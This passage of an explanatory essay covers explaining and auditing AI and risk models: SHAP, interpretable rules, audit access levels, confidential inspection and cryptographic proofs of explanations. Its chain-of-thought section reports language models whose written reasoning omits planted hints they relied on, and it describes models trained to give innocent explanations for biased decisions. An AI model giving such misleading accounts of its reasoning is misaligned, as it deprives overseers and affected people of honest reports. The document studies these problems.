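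The explanation also depends on which model the provider chooses. On data about diabetes patients, a linear regression and a random forest gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain that prediction differently for each model. A provider could try several equally accurate models and deploy the one with the most presentable explanations.

Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where the parties' interests conflict, such as a refused loan. A company that helps doctors use its skin-cancer model has a strong incentive to choose the most informative explanation. Interests also mostly align for the eye-screening model, except where a clinic profits from unnecessary treatment, but they conflict when the prosecution presents a risk score.

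They conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, but it undervalues explanations that an affected person can check for mistakes or act on. If a bank says that £10,000 more income would have changed its decision, the applicant can reapply with the extra income and hold the bank to what it said. Such an explanation can't rule out that the bank had other reasons, but it is useful even if the bank did.

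### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this text often omits what mattered to the answer. A doctor or lawyer could easily mistake it for a record of how the model reached that answer.

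In one experiment, researchers added a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C". The models usually gave that answer, even though they would often have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025.

Some omissions from a model's explanation can be detected only with access to its internals. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation, but when the researchers traced the model's internal computation, they found it had worked backwards from the hint. An outside user could have removed the hint and discovered that the answer changed, but could not have seen how the model had used the hint.

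Barez and colleagues mention a critique that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found omissions on ordinary questions without hints. The method, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it, is to ask a model both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" If the model answers "yes" to both and argues for each answer, at least one of the arguments cannot be the real reason. Models trained to reason at length do better than others, according to a research review in *Lie to Me* (2026).

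People still rely on a model's written reasoning in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

Customers of the largest providers do not even see the full reasoning text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and newer Claude models return the summary only on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral return the raw text, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

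The summary may also be missing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Depending on the prompt, the summary was empty in 7%, 20% or 50% of cases, although OpenAI had billed for thousands of tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning.

The reasons for withholding this text resemble those for withholding weights. Anthropic cites misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage when it introduced its first reasoning models in 2024. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want competitors to train on the text. He objected that developers could no longer see key details of how a model handled their prompts.

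Withholding the reasoning text has a real drawback, since one study cited in *Lie to Me* found that hidden reasoning may be more faithful than the visible answer. But publishing it would not solve the problem, because DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning is visible and still left out the hint most of the time.

A clinician or lawyer can check a model's stated reason by changing that fact in the input and running the model again. If the stated reason for recommending surgery is a scan result, the clinician can remove the result and run the case several more times, since answers can vary by chance. If the model keeps recommending surgery with similar confidence, the scan was probably not decisive. This check requires only ordinary access to the model, but it works only for reasons someone thinks to test.

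### Publishing a simple model

A provider that publishes a simple model cannot misrepresent how it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should use *interpretable* models for important decisions, meaning models that developers restrict to a form people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. Anyone could publish those rules on a single page, and a defendant could apply them without a computer.

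A short rule also makes clerical mistakes less likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With two entries, it is about 2%. Judges would also see which factors the rule omits. COMPAS omits the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Rudin argues that simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones on records with meaningful features, such as age or income, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, accuracy varied by at most 1% between methods. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing methods did. This weakens the argument that regulators should not give up accuracy for explanations, since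 they may not have to choose.

Rudin's case for simple models is weaker for images. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages there and that interpretability is much harder to define. She thinks researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but nobody could reduce the eye-screening model to three rules about pixels. Bordt and colleagues add that insisting on simple models might hold back innovation. They expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that has tested this when the parties' interests conflict.

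Commercial incentives are another obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction has little to sell once customers can do the calculation themselves, and Rudin sees no solution without government policy. A court or public agency could commission a simple model and pay for the work once.

Publishing the rule gives everyone the reasons, factors, architecture and weights. A defendant can prove that the court miscalculated a score, and a researcher can test the rule on new cases. Publication does not show that the rule is accurate or fair, or that the court entered the right facts. Publication also ends any protection that secrecy provided, but this matters little for a rule based on age and past crimes, which defendants cannot change.

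### Testing from outside

When the model has to stay secret, a provider can let auditors query it. The auditors choose the inputs, see the outputs and can compare them with what happened. This *black-box* testing exposed the flaws in Epic's sepsis model, and it would expose a classifier that sorts defendants by race.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access. Black-box tests measure how the deployed system behaves, work for any kind of model, and carry less risk of a leak than deeper access.

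In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept that such tests are useful but argue that they miss too much. No auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so rare failures may go unnoticed. An auditor who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model is safe or whether a separate filter is blocking its bad outputs. A developer who knows what the tests contain can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues distinguish these levels of access:

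| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Accuracy tests, query attacks and transfer attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | More efficient searches for failures |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy the weights | Gradient-based attacks, study of activations, further training to reveal hidden abilities |
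| White-box | The weights themselves | The ability to copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results | Tracing faults to the data or to design choices |

How much access an audit needs depends on its purpose. A court needs only the scores and later outcomes to find error rates by group, but an auditor needs much more access to find out how badly a model would fail if its weights leaked. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, white-box attacks on one defended model succeeded nearly three times as often as a query attack, so an auditor limited to queries would have seriously underestimated the danger.

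The affected person and the public can receive the results of a black-box test without learning about the model's internals. The results show only how the model performed on the cases tested at the time of the test, not how it performs on other cases or whether the provider has changed it since.

### Inspection under confidentiality

Auditors can examine a model's internals without making them public, and Casper and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The provider can run the auditor's procedures on its own servers through a research interface and return only the results. It can invite auditors to a secure room on its premises. Or it can hand over material under strict legal duties, as companies do with financial auditors, who sign confidentiality agreements and must avoid conflicts of interest.

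A research interface gives auditors nearly everything that full access does, because they seldom need their own copy of the weights. They can write tests on a mock version of the model and submit them to run on the real one. Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. Casper and colleagues think that a small sample of weights would reveal little, but that the products of weights and activations might let an auditor reconstruct the model. They therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a provider objects to a request.

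On-site inspections are common in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need not pose a greater risk than a company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Courts already use confidential review. For example, a New Jersey court order gave a defence expert the source code of DNA software. Under the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a data protection authority or court can examine a disputed trade secret and decide how much of it the affected person may see.

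These arrangements let a skilled examiner look for hidden faults and check whether the provider's explanations match the model. The affected person gets only the examiner's conclusion and has to trust it. That trust is easier to justify when the examiner says what access they had, since a finding of no serious faults is much weaker evidence after a week of queries than after a study of the weights. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an examiner could properly check a system built by a large team without considerable staff and money, even with all its code and data.

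### Proving that the explanation came from the model

An inspection also cannot show that the bank still uses the model the auditor inspected, or that it used that model for a particular applicant. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, address this with cryptography. Their system works as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes a *commitment*, a short string computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot find different weights that would produce the same one.
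2. An applicant submits their data along with a random number.
3. The bank adds this to a random number of its own, to which it has also committed. The sum determines the altered records that LIME needs, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
4. The bank runs the model, computes the LIME explanation, and returns both with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a file that shows that the bank did the calculations correctly with the committed weights, without revealing them.
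5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the public commitment.

Proving every step of LIME's fitting procedure would be slow, so the bank proves only that its result is close to the best possible one. LIME fits a linear model w by minimizing l(w), which combines the model's errors with a penalty for complexity. A standard technique gives a lower bound g on l(w) across all linear models. If l(w) − g is at most some small number ε for the bank's model, then its l(w) is within ε of the minimum.

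Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small neural networks trained on three datasets about income and credit. The table also includes BorderLIME, a variant that first finds a nearby record with the opposite decision. This helps applicants far from the decision boundary, because standard LIME has nothing to compare if the bank would refuse every altered version of their record.

| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
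|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

At 1.17 minutes each, one 64-processor server like theirs could produce about 1,200 explanations a day, enough for many lenders. But the networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units, or roughly 700 weights at most, whereas an image classifier has millions, so these timings are a poor guide to how long explanations would take for the eye-screening model. A simple risk score would be much easier to handle.

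The system prevents the deception in the bouncer problem because the bank cannot invent a new model for each applicant. If an auditor inspects the model behind a published commitment, later proofs also show that the bank is still using that model.

However, Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the bank could commit to a model trained to produce innocent explanations for biased decisions. The proof would still be valid, because LIME would have run correctly on that model. The architecture has to be public, so an auditor might notice a separate detector like the one Slack and colleagues used, but a network could learn the same behaviour within an ordinary architecture. To rule this out, the bank would have to prove how it trained the model or allow an inspection.

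The system also does not determine which explanation method is best. It stops the bank from changing LIME's settings for a difficult applicant, but the bank can still choose settings that suit it at the start. The explanations can still leak the model, even though the proof reveals nothing further about the weights.

### What each recipient can use

The remedies give different people different information. The table lists what each recipient could do with that information and how much it would help an attacker who obtained it. Providers should assume that attackers will see anything published and much of what goes to affected people, clinicians and courts. Attackers would get information held by an auditor under confidentiality only through a leak.

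| Information | Affected person | Clinician or judge | Auditor | Public | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | Correct a mistake, contest the decision or do better next time | Decide whether to rely on this output | Compare the stated reasons with the model's behaviour | Little use, and publication may expose the person | Usually little if in words; exact figures can reveal a simple model |
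| Factors used | See which records to check | Notice what the model ignores or counts twice | Choose which inputs to vary | Debate whether the factors are acceptable | Little if people cannot change them; more if they can do so cheaply |
| Test results | Argue that the model is unreliable for people like them | Decide how much weight the output deserves | Repeat the tests and look for gaps | Compare products and hold institutions to account | Little from error rates; more from details of successful attacks |
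| Architecture | Almost no use | Almost no use | Design suitable tests and interpret the weights | Check proofs like those in ExpProof | Some help in choosing a surrogate, though attackers can often guess it |
| Weights | Recalculate a simple score; otherwise no use without an expert | The same | Run the strongest attacks and look for hidden faults | Let any researcher test the model | A perfect copy and white-box attacks; serious for image models, minor for scores based on fixed records |
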